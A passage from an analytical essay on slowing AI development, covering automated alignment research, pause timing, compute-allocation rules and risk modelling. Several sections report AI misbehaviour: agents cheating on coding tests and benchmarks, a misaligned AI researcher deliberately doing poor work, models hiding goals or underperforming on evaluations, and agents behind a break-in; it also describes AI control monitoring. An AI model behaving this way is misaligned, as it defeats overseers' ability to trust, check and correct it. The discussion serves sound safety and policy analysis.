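Combining the evidence is another judgment that has no score. Suppose a new system initially seems as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, which has a 20 percent chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 10 percent, a hundred times higher, although none of the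 papers contains a mistake that a reviewer could find. This problem is worse when copies of one AI system write all the papers, because they share their training and so may share their assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find for other reasons too. Developers train agents on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would make, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to read. Some errors are still obvious. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time by default. Nobody knows how many less obvious errors get past reviewers.

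Researchers have two main ideas for training agents to do this work well. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But to confirm that it does, someone has to evaluate the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which tries to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim. Some of the smaller judgments remain hard, and existing methods have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

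There is disagreement about how much of alignment can be turned into scored problems. Once researchers understand a failure well enough to build a benchmark for it, agents can start reducing it, and Chen and colleagues suggest generating such tests automatically from a few examples of a newly found failure. Many dangerous behaviours might become scored problems this way, but that leaves failures nobody has seen yet and those that appear only when a system is capable enough to hide them. Even Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which presents the favourable results, describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

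### When the AI researcher may itself be misaligned

The argument so far has assumed that the AI system doing the research is trying to help. A misaligned system may have a reason to do poor work on purpose, because a successor with the goals people intend would not pursue the system's own goals. It could hold back useful ideas or favour research that looks promising but leads nowhere. Developers might mistake this for the ordinary difficulty of science. The plan would then fail at its first step, when they wrongly concluded that the system was not scheming.

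Current agents sometimes cheat, though mostly to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues' monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In a few, it disguised a step that the rules forbade. None of these became a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their experiments, which offered no simple score to exploit.

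Defenders of the plan answer that a system can do useful work without being trusted. Developers can limit it to problems with hidden tests, where deliberately poor work gets a poor score, and run its experiments in an environment it cannot tamper with. They can also design their monitoring on the assumption that the system is hostile, and have another model attempt sabotage to see whether the monitors catch it. Researchers call this approach AI control. It is easier with today's models, which often write out their intentions in their reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways.

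These defences are strongest for work that can be scored. When a system proposes a research direction or judges how ten papers fit together, it can do harm with an answer that a competent and honest researcher might also have given. Using AI systems as monitors helps only if they do it well, and Li and colleagues found that current research agents could not locate reward hacks well enough. The usual reply is that the first system in the chain does not need to be perfectly aligned, only safe enough to use at its own level of ability, which should be easier to establish than the safety of a superintelligence. The people relying on it still have to judge this correctly, at the first step and at each later one.

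### How fast the research would have to go

If alignment needs hundreds or thousands of years of human-speed work, as Plan A's co-author guesses, AI systems would have to speed it up enormously to finish within a short slowdown. The last column gives the share of the work that could still be done at human speed if AI did the rest instantly, which is a generous assumption.

| Progress needed, at human speed | Speed-up to finish in 10 years | Speed-up to finish in 5 years | Most that could stay at human speed over 5 years |
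|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 times | 20 times | 5% |
| 300 years | 30 times | 60 times | 1.7% |
| 1,000 years | 100 times | 200 times | 0.5% |
| 3,000 years | 300 times | 600 times | 0.2% |

Even for the smallest figure in the table, alignment research would have to go 50 times faster to finish within a two-year slowdown, the upper end of what Amodei asks for. Amodei presumably thinks the problem is much smaller. If solving it would take ten years at human speed, the research would have to go five times faster.

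No company has published evidence that alignment research is going ten times faster, let alone a hundred. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents run, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the work goes. Computing power also limits how many experiments anyone can run. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Chen and colleagues point out that certain failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so agents could not test hundreds of fixes for them in 30-minute runs. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

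Agent use at OpenAI more than tripled relative to human labour in under three months. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes Anthropic's filing for a share offering, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That definition concerns AI progress in general, and such a speed-up would also bring dangerous systems closer. It would help alignment only to the extent that companies directed the extra labour to alignment research and agents did that kind of work well.

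If people have to check the results, that checking, like any other work done at human speed, has to fit within the slowdown. Running more copies of an AI system produces more findings to review. Extra years give people time to repeat experiments and debate what they mean, and hiring more reviewers would also help. But if the problem needs a thousand years of progress, a five-year slowdown leaves room for only five years of human-speed work. People would have to trust AI systems for nearly everything else, including judgments that nobody yet knows how to check.

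## At what capability level to slow down, and whether human level is too late

During a slowdown, researchers can only get help from AI systems that exist when it begins. If companies stopped improving their models today, researchers would have agents that do well on problems that can be scored and badly on open-ended ones. If companies continued until they had AI that matched top human experts, researchers would have far better help, but that AI could do great harm if it were misaligned.

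People propose three main starting points for a slowdown. Some want a pause as soon as governments can arrange one. The AI Futures Project wants a hard slowdown starting at about the Automated Coder level. Others would wait for "human level", a term people use loosely. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), an essay against waiting, uses it to mean AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people, which is a lower bar than top-expert AI. If the takeoff period lasts about 18 months, the dispute is over only a year or two, but AI could change more in that time than in the decade before it.

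### The case for waiting

The 2023 open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, the best model of the time. In the debate that followed, some safety researchers argued for a conditional pause. Developers would continue until standard tests showed that a model had reached a set level of danger, then stop until they could show that the harm would not occur. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without people. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls a related idea the "surgical pause". Its supporters argue that if the world can pause for only six months, it should do so right before dangerous AI arrives, because alignment research goes better with more advanced models to experiment on.

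Much of the appeal of slowing down at human level comes from how much AIs could then help with alignment research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, said that people without AI help would probably not solve alignment in ten years. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years. Three years at that speed would give each copy 300 years of thinking. This assumes the AI researchers are already honest and aligned, so part of the problem has to be solved before they can help.

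Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the dangerous system itself, which is another reason to wait until then to slow down. In some of his scenarios, the best plan is even to speed up first. In one example, sufficiently capable AI would arrive after five years by default, but it is best to launch it after 1.3 years. These results, like the rest of his analysis, are based only on the interests of people alive today. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone can accept Bostrom's point about late research without agreeing that developers should speed up, since the burst would also come if they reached the dangerous system slowly.

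Supporters of the conditional pause also expected people to become more willing to stop as the evidence of danger became clearer, so a late pause might last longer than an early one. They thought a conditional pause would be easier to agree on because few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

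The remaining argument is that the time available for pausing is limited and should be saved for later. Katja Grace (2026), who rejects this argument in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, describes it as the belief in a stock of "pausing credit" that would allow only a few months. Such a limit clearly exists for a company or country that slows down alone, because it can stop only until its rivals catch up. It is harder to see why an agreement among all the leading developers would be limited to a fixed number of months. One reader of Grace's essay, who doubted some of her other conclusions, knew of nobody who thinks an international pause is feasible but could last only a few months. Political support might still run out, but it can also grow during a pause.

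### Why the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's members said they were confident that it would be good to slow down hard from roughly the Automated Coder, which they define as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for when that point will come range from 2027 to 2030, and each of them is very unsure. Some think slowing down hard today would clearly do more good than harm on average, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them support a moderate slowdown now, as practice.

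They hesitate about an earlier start because slowing down today would mostly delay the Automated Coder, and would lengthen the takeoff period by less. They most want extra time late in the takeoff period, when moving too quickly is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. One of their own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of compute for capability research, has the drawback of gaining most of its time at fairly low levels of capability. Extra time at low levels does have the advantage that rivals have less to copy or steal while the leaders' models are weaker.

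In Gan's model, a pause near the end of the takeoff period adds more risk than it removes, which is a reason not to wait for top-expert AI before pausing. The best time to start is either at the Automated Coder or about halfway through the takeoff period, depending on the assumptions about safety research. But the model leaves out any danger from AI beyond the top-expert level, and a late pause looks better if most of the danger lies there.

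Plan A is meant to get some of both by slowing development for years, then pausing in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of top human experts. If developers raced to that level and then paused, people would have much less time to notice problems along the way.

### Policing research that small groups can do

The essay against waiting for human level gives several reasons why a late pause would be harder to carry out. One is that AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research. One person in a garage with the latest model might then do work that used to take a team of PhDs, and governments would have more trouble catching people who broke the rules.

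Cheating also becomes more tempting as AI becomes more useful. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause. Antra argues that a country gets little use from a weapon of mass destruction unless others know about it, whereas an AI system benefits its owner even in secret. Antra also thinks that capability research already needs little compute, and that few outsiders attempt it because they expect the leading companies to get there first. If a government held those companies back, outsiders would have more reason to try.

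Small-scale automated research is already cheap, as Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment failures showed. A small group could use the same approach to search for better performance. However, methods that work on a small model may not work on frontier models, and the agents in those experiments ran on Claude, which Anthropic hosts and can monitor.

The best reply relies on this dependence on hosted models. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that only models at least nine months old may do or assist AI research. If the strongest models run on a few companies' servers, auditors with access to those companies could look for AI research in the models' activity, including research by outside customers. Training a rival to the frontier models would also require many chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that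 countries could declare. A reader of the conversation with antra, commenting on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, guessed that governments can track about a hundred times as much compute as they can never track.

The reply holds as long as the strongest models stay on monitored servers and a hundredth of the world's compute is too little to reach the frontier. If someone publishes or steals a model that can do AI research by itself, the person in the garage can use it without a company's permission. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state. The policing objection is therefore a good reason to stop before there are copies of such a model that nobody can recall, which could happen well before top-expert AI.

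### Capability research speeding up first

Automated AI researchers will probably speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability is easier to measure. According to the essay against waiting, recent models have gained more in mathematics and coding than in writing or philosophy. If a developer waits until AI can help with safety research, that AI may already have pushed capability far ahead.

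Suppose that at some stage AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. While companies race, each step in capability then comes with less than a third of the safety research it used to, and a few months of racing could undo a lot of earlier work. If companies stop capability research at this stage, the imbalance no longer does harm, and each month of safety research achieves three times as much as it would without AI. In this example, the imbalance is a reason to stop soon after AI becomes useful for research, but it doesn't show that stopping before then would be better.

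A cap on the models used for AI research could even reverse the imbalance. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from its nine-month rule, so safety researchers could use newer models than capability researchers. If companies abused the exemptions, the group would drop them or require companies to publish their safety work, so that any capability gains also helped competitors. The exemptions work only if auditors can tell safety research from capability research, which the group expects regulators to find very difficult. If they can't, the reply is much weaker, because a pause would have to stop both kinds of research or neither.

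### Noticing the level in time

Anyone who plans to stop at a certain capability level has to know when AI reaches it. The AI Futures Project accepts that by the time people agree the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that it takes less than a year, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than four years, and a 75 percent chance that it takes less than ten. By these estimates, if governments waited for the first level and then took a year to arrange a pause, there would be a 25 percent chance that AI reached the second level before the pause began. If they took four years, the chance would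 be 50 percent.

The Automated Coder comes earlier, which gives governments more time to act. The table shows how much of the takeoff period would have passed before a pause took effect, for different delays after the Automated Coder.

| Delay before the pause takes effect | 6-month takeoff period | 18-month takeoff period | 36-month takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 17% | 8% |
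| 12 months | Already over | 67% | 33% |
| 24 months | Already over | Already over | 67% |

Most of the danger in Gan's 18-month scenario comes in the last three months, so a government could take a year to act and still avoid most of it, but 16 months would be too late.

People disagree widely about how long the delay would be. In 2023, critics of the conditional pause warned that political deals take years, so it would be too late to start negotiating only after a trigger. A reader of Grace's essay expects the governments to fail in their first round of talks, try again, and then agree on a pause that starts two years later. Other readers answered that the US government had just shown it could move quickly by placing controls on Fable, an Anthropic model. One of them thought the government could achieve about 80 percent of a proper pause by telling the big American companies to stop and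 working out the details afterwards. The AI Futures Project also thinks the US could impose a slowdown on its own companies with almost no preparation. The fast and slow estimates could both be right if a domestic order takes weeks and an agreement with China takes years.

Under the nine-month rule, a model that finished training in January could not help build its successors until October, however capable it was. This avoids the problem of judging whether AI has reached the Automated Coder, because an auditor only needs to know when a model finished training. The rule would slow progress most if AI systems were about to improve each other very quickly, so people who don't expect that would lose little by accepting it.

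Rules with a capability threshold need reliable measurements, and companies might train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks and by having AI auditors check for deliberate underperformance. Evaluators would need access to models that companies use internally and have not released. Some are gaining it: METR has employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and many companies have begun to share information for its risk report. Monitoring is a good answer to the objection if this access spreads faster than capability grows, and if governments put the rules in place before the Automated Coder arrives rather than waiting for proof that it has.

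### Putting off the decision

Developers who see the danger may still continue past human level. Stopping there would mean giving up enormous profits and possibly watching a competitor build the same system, and nobody can measure the risk of continuing. The essay against waiting argues that companies cannot assess that risk rationally under this pressure, and that lobbyists will fight hardest against a pause when AI is most valuable.

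A government can keep choosing to delay a stop even when never stopping is the worst option. Suppose it gives future losses half the weight of present ones. Stopping causes a loss of 10 units whenever it happens, and each month of waiting adds 2 units of expected harm. Stopping now counts as a loss of 10, while stopping next month counts as half of 12, or 6, so the government waits. A month later, the same calculation leads it to wait again. After a year, it has accepted 24 units of expected harm to put off a loss of 10.

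Bostrom describes how people might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, like a swimmer who always finds a reason not to get into cold water. People could keep postponing a stop to AI development in the same way.

The usual remedy is to commit early. The government in the example would gladly agree today to stop next month, since that seems easier than stopping now, and it would be better off if it could not change its mind. A conditional pause written into law works the same way, because the government makes the decision while the sacrifice still seems far away. But a later government can repeal the law, and the AI Futures Project lists the government changing its mind among the reasons a pause planned for the Automated Coder might never happen.

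Practicing a pause might make a later stop more likely. Grace argues that many people withhold support for a pause because they believe it is impossible, and that a first pause would show it can be done and leave mechanisms in place for a second. She thinks nobody should want to try the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters.

Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one when they need it. Several of Grace's readers raised the same concern. One compared an early pause to Covid restrictions, which he thought had made the public less willing to accept similar measures again. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would barely notice a halt in AI research. A third thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them.

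Nobody has data on this, but the size of the trial matters. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a pilot that requires companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for safety research. If the pilot disappoints, companies will have lost little and opponents will have a weak case against trying again. The pilot would teach auditors how to check compute use and companies how to work with auditors. But it would not test whether a government can make companies give up their most profitable product, which is the part of a late pause most likely to fail.

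The essay against waiting expresses the hope that people who lose their jobs to AI will demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the financial interests opposing it. If so, a late pause might have more support than an early one. But the job losses would also make politics hard to predict, and a government might pay the workers instead of pausing AI development.

### Systems that already deceive

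The most serious objection to waiting until human level is that the AI systems may already be misaligned and hiding it when the pause begins. A capable system that understands its situation could do this until it no longer needs to. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gives this as a main reason why developers cannot simply fix problems as they appear. If a human-level system is already hiding its goals, researchers would be relying on it to help align its successors, and a longer pause would only give it more time.

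The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, during a security test of OpenAI's agents, shows how warnings may arrive. It happened before AI could do catastrophic damage, but people learned about the agents' behaviour from the damage it did cause. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The mood among researchers changed only then. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes many of them as optimistic a few months earlier. Altman called the break-in the first security incident he had felt viscerally, and confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the model or models involved.

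Observers disagree about what the break-in shows about the agents' goals. One, quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, thinks the test put the models in a situation they avoid in ordinary use, and sees no sign that they want to cause harm. Even if that is right, the incident is evidence only about systems that misbehave in ways people can discover. A system capable enough to wait would have good reason to give no warning. If incidents became rarer as models improved, that could mean alignment was working or that the models had learned to hide their misbehavior better.

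Advocates of a late pause answer that the nine-month rule would postpone the time when AI systems can sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. Plan A would also hand over the research in stages. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would begin with strong controls, in which independently trained AI systems monitor one another and teams of testers keep trying to defeat the defences. They would next build top-expert systems that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. They would then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

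These measures work best if developers introduce them while systems are still too weak to defeat them. A company that races to human level and then adds controls has to hope that its system did not learn to deceive along the way. The objection is therefore much stronger against a sudden pause at human level than against a slowdown that starts earlier and reaches human level gradually.

A common argument against stopping earlier is that although systems too weak to deceive anyone are safer to study, the lessons may not apply to stronger ones. This argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now that researchers have models that deceive and cheat.

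Weak transfer favours a much later pause only if most of what researchers learn becomes useless, for example because companies adopt a new kind of AI system during takeoff. In Gan's test, a pause at the Automated Coder keeps nearly three quarters of its benefit even if half of the lessons lose their value.

### Now or at the Automated Coder

Someone persuaded that human level is too late for a first slowdown still has to choose between starting now and starting at the Automated Coder, and that choice depends partly on how likely each slowdown is to happen. Suppose a year's pause at the Automated Coder would cut the risk by 30 percentage points and a year's pause now would cut it by 15. Waiting is the better bet if the later pause is more than half as likely to happen as the earlier one. Waiting therefore makes sense for someone who thinks governments will be ready and willing to pause at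 the Automated Coder, while someone who expects them to act too late or back out has reason to prefer the smaller gain from pausing now.

The same test is a reason not to wait until the middle of the takeoff period. Even where Gan finds that starting then is best, it cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for the earlier pause. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the later pause were at least 94 percent as likely to happen as the earlier one, which is hard to believe given the problems of noticing and deciding.

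The comparison becomes harder if the early slowdown affects the later one. A country that slows now uses up some of its lead over rivals. However, the AI Futures Project argues that the lead may be worth little if the country's companies cannot protect their models from theft. Companies working at full speed might soon build a very capable model that a rival steals. If they slowed down and improved their security first, they could have a larger lead when AI reached dangerous levels. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give auditors experience.

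The group thinks aggressive slowing should begin immediately if the Automated Coder is very near, so its members disagree about what to do now partly because their forecasts differ. A footnote to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* says that by the time governments have the support and the policies to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level. The earliest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts is 2027, and negotiating an agreement with China could take until after then.

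## Rules for slowing development

A government that slows AI development needs rules that companies can follow and inspectors can check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four for the United States: a pause during which companies use all their compute to serve customers, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a ban on using recent models in AI research, and a cap on the risk each company may run. The group would begin with the pause, which needs almost no preparation. It would then move to either the minimum shares or the ban on recent models, and add the risk cap once competent assessors exist. The later rules limit the danger more directly but are harder to check.

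### All compute for customers

During the pause, companies may run their existing models for customers (inference) but must leave any other chips idle. An inspector must confirm that companies are not using any chips to train or improve a model.

Governments could slow AI training by physically limiting the connections between server racks. Training a large model requires chips in many racks to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer does not. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections at ordinary internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes a second. The connections would be 4,000 times slower, but AI agents could keep working because they mostly send text.

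An inspector could also measure the electric current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current during idle time and inference, then trained a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records normal work, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

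Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause. They could generate training data before the pause begins, store customers' conversations to train on later, or pay an outside firm to produce data for them. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Human engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models throughout the pause.

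If a pause stopped only large training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods and apply them all at once when training resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and adds that rivals could steal the unused methods during the pause. The customers-only rule mostly avoids the overhang by stopping experiments too.

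The customers-only pause also stops safety research that needs compute. If half of the usual learning continued without that research, as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder would leave about a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent if safety research continued as usual. The AI Futures Project treats the customers-only pause as a stopgap.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

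The second option lets development continue on a small budget. In the group's example, companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. This would be a drastic change. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at most 27 percent of compute spending went to serving paying customers.

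An inspector has to know what every chip is doing and sort the work into categories. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how to count compute already create loopholes in laws based on compute thresholds. The hardest distinction is between safety research and capability research, because much of the work serves both and the company knows far more than the regulator about an experiment's purpose.

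Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to remove the need for inspectors to distinguish it from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company published the work.

A company that must publish everything will not want to use its best code and methods in safety experiments, and research on outdated systems may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a 5 percent safety share, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, except things like code that reveals a model's architecture. They could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make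 sure any capability gains were made public. If this produced safety progress without much capability progress, the share would rise to 25 percent.

Publication is a weaker deterrent when competitors cannot use what a company publishes, for example because the method works only with an architecture the company has kept secret. Publication also gives Chinese companies the same information, so the group would require American companies to publish all their AI research only as part of an international deal.

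Two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean, have since proposed a different way to handle mixed research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They would cap capability research and count any work with a capability benefit toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very fast AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

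Under this proposal, companies would log every computing job and regularly publish how they divided their compute. They would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classed as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would check the report. On the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent. In Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, the company would progress about 18 percent faster than the rule intended.

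A rule that fixes the share of compute used for capability research slows the early part of the takeoff period most. Gan considers a rule that cuts this share from 50 to 7.7 percent, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. By Gan's formulas, the company starts at 39 percent of its full speed, but its compute grows enough to bring it back to about 75 percent by the time it is halfway to top-expert AI. About 11 of the 12 months of delay come before that halfway point. The remaining progress, which accounts for three quarters of the danger, takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9.

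### Only older models in AI research

A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research has the opposite pattern. It matters little while models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. In Gan's scenario, a model from nine months before the Automated Coder does research only about 17 percent more slowly than the Automated Coder. If development ran at full speed, a model from nine months before top-expert AI would be more than six times slower than that AI. The real gap would be smaller because the rule itself slows development. Gan finds that companies would have to use models 21 months old to delay progress by a full year, so a nine-month rule would delay it by less than a year.

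Inspectors have to see which model does each piece of AI research. Lifland points out that they also have to account for all of a company's compute, since the company could run its newest model on chips nobody was watching. It could also use a competitor's model, or hire an outside firm to do research with a recent public one. The rule therefore needs much of the same accounting as minimum shares, even though it doesn't limit compute.

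Cryptography could help to check which model produced a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves this. It uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so auditors could probably use it only on a sample of answers. It also could not check answers that a company had hidden from them.

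This rule adds time late, so it can backfire if safety research is weak. Gan finds that if the research produces no knowledge, the 21-month version raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, about three times the increase from the limit on capability research.

### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option limits danger directly. Several independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company, and could forbid any company from exceeding 1 percent a month.

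That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which spreads a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months and three companies to get roughly 1 percent a month for each company. The group calls this enormously high and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the event would be far worse.

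A risk cap slows companies most when their systems are most dangerous, which will usually be late in the takeoff period. It also gives them reasons to reduce risk in other ways, such as using a safer method that needs ten times as much compute, or withdrawing a model that they catch trying to shape its successor's goals. Companies that found good evidence that their systems were safe could go faster.

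A monthly cap on risk is hard to enforce because nobody can observe the risk. Assessors would have to estimate it in advance, since an irreversible catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the estimate, and AI could change quickly between assessments. METR's published risk report, the nearest existing example, gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute would be easier to enforce, because it is easier to catch a company breaking it or an official taking a bribe to ignore it. A monthly risk cap also gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that would produce results only years later.

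### Fixed dates or fixed risk

The first three options limit what companies do with compute. In Gan's model, they fix how long development takes, whatever researchers learn about safety, so the risk depends on how good that research turns out to be. A risk cap instead fixes the monthly risk, and companies have to wait until they know enough about safety to continue. The cap delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

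Gan tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and the danger that remains after the takeoff period. He adjusts each rule to use one year of delay. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent under all ten sets.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
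| Older models only | Between 12 points higher and 36 points lower |
| Monthly risk cap | Between 24 points higher and 74 points lower |

A cap on monthly risk can raise the total risk because it doesn't limit the number of months. If researchers learn slowly, a company can spend a long time just under the cap. The two rules that move compute into safety research early are more reliable, since what researchers learn makes all later development safer.

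### Promising low risk and a limited delay

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that no capability will arrive more than a year late, because a rival could overtake the country during a longer delay. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

The calculation starts at the end of the takeoff period, when the system is most dangerous.

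1. Without any safety knowledge, simply having top-expert AI in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. Gan sets the cap at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard therefore has to fall about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings.
2. If a company put all its compute into safety research, it would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual. Each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
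3. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which gives 30 months in total.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, acquiring the required knowledge takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If it is half as productive, the minimum rises to more than 34 months, and no rule can both secure the knowledge and meet the limit. This happens whenever productivity is below 57 percent (17.2/30) of Gan's assumption. A regulator who cannot rule out productivity that low cannot promise both, because changing the order of the work would not produce the knowledge any sooner.

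Passing this test doesn't guarantee success, since a company that spends all 30 months on safety research never develops the system. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. The company first spends 12 months at the Automated Coder stage, using all its compute for safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, reaching each later level of capability exactly a year late.

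Growing compute makes the replay possible. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Research that would have used 50 percent of the company's compute a year earlier now uses 12.5 percent, and the other 87.5 percent can go to safety. During the replay, the company learns almost as fast as it did in the first year.

The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The plan needs more than the 57 percent minimum mainly because moving to a stronger system adds step hazard, which requires one more halving. Gan does not know whether any plan works if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level. At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

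The residual risk is low because of the early learning. The monthly cap alone would allow much more risk, since a company that stayed exactly at Gan's cap for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. In the learn-first plan, the hazard reaches the cap only at the end.

Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. That figure understates the disruption, because they would receive no services for the first 30 months. The percentage is small because Gan expects most of the five-year value to come later, when companies have far more compute and better models. If the full-speed takeoff period were 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent.

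A company with no customers would have no sales revenue, yet the plan needs its compute to quadruple every year. Gan assumes that compute grows whatever the rule, so the model leaves out who would pay for it. A government could subsidise the company, or the company could learn for less time and keep some customers. At the assumed productivity, the smallest loss is 4.1 percent of five-year services, when the company learns for 7.5 months, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent.

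### What the result assumes

Like the 12-month pause example, this example relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to those judgments. Gan also chose values for how fast compute grows, how much it speeds up research, and how companies divide it when developing AI at full speed.

The next table applies Gan's minimum test to different inputs, changing one at a time.

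| Case | Hazard must fall | Fastest possible learning time | Productivity needed, relative to Gan's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 57-fold | 17.2 months | 57% |
| Stricter cap of 1% a month per company | 94-fold | 19.3 months | 64% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75% | 12-fold | 10.5 months | 35% |
| 6 months of delay allowed instead of 12 | 57-fold | 17.2 months | 72% |

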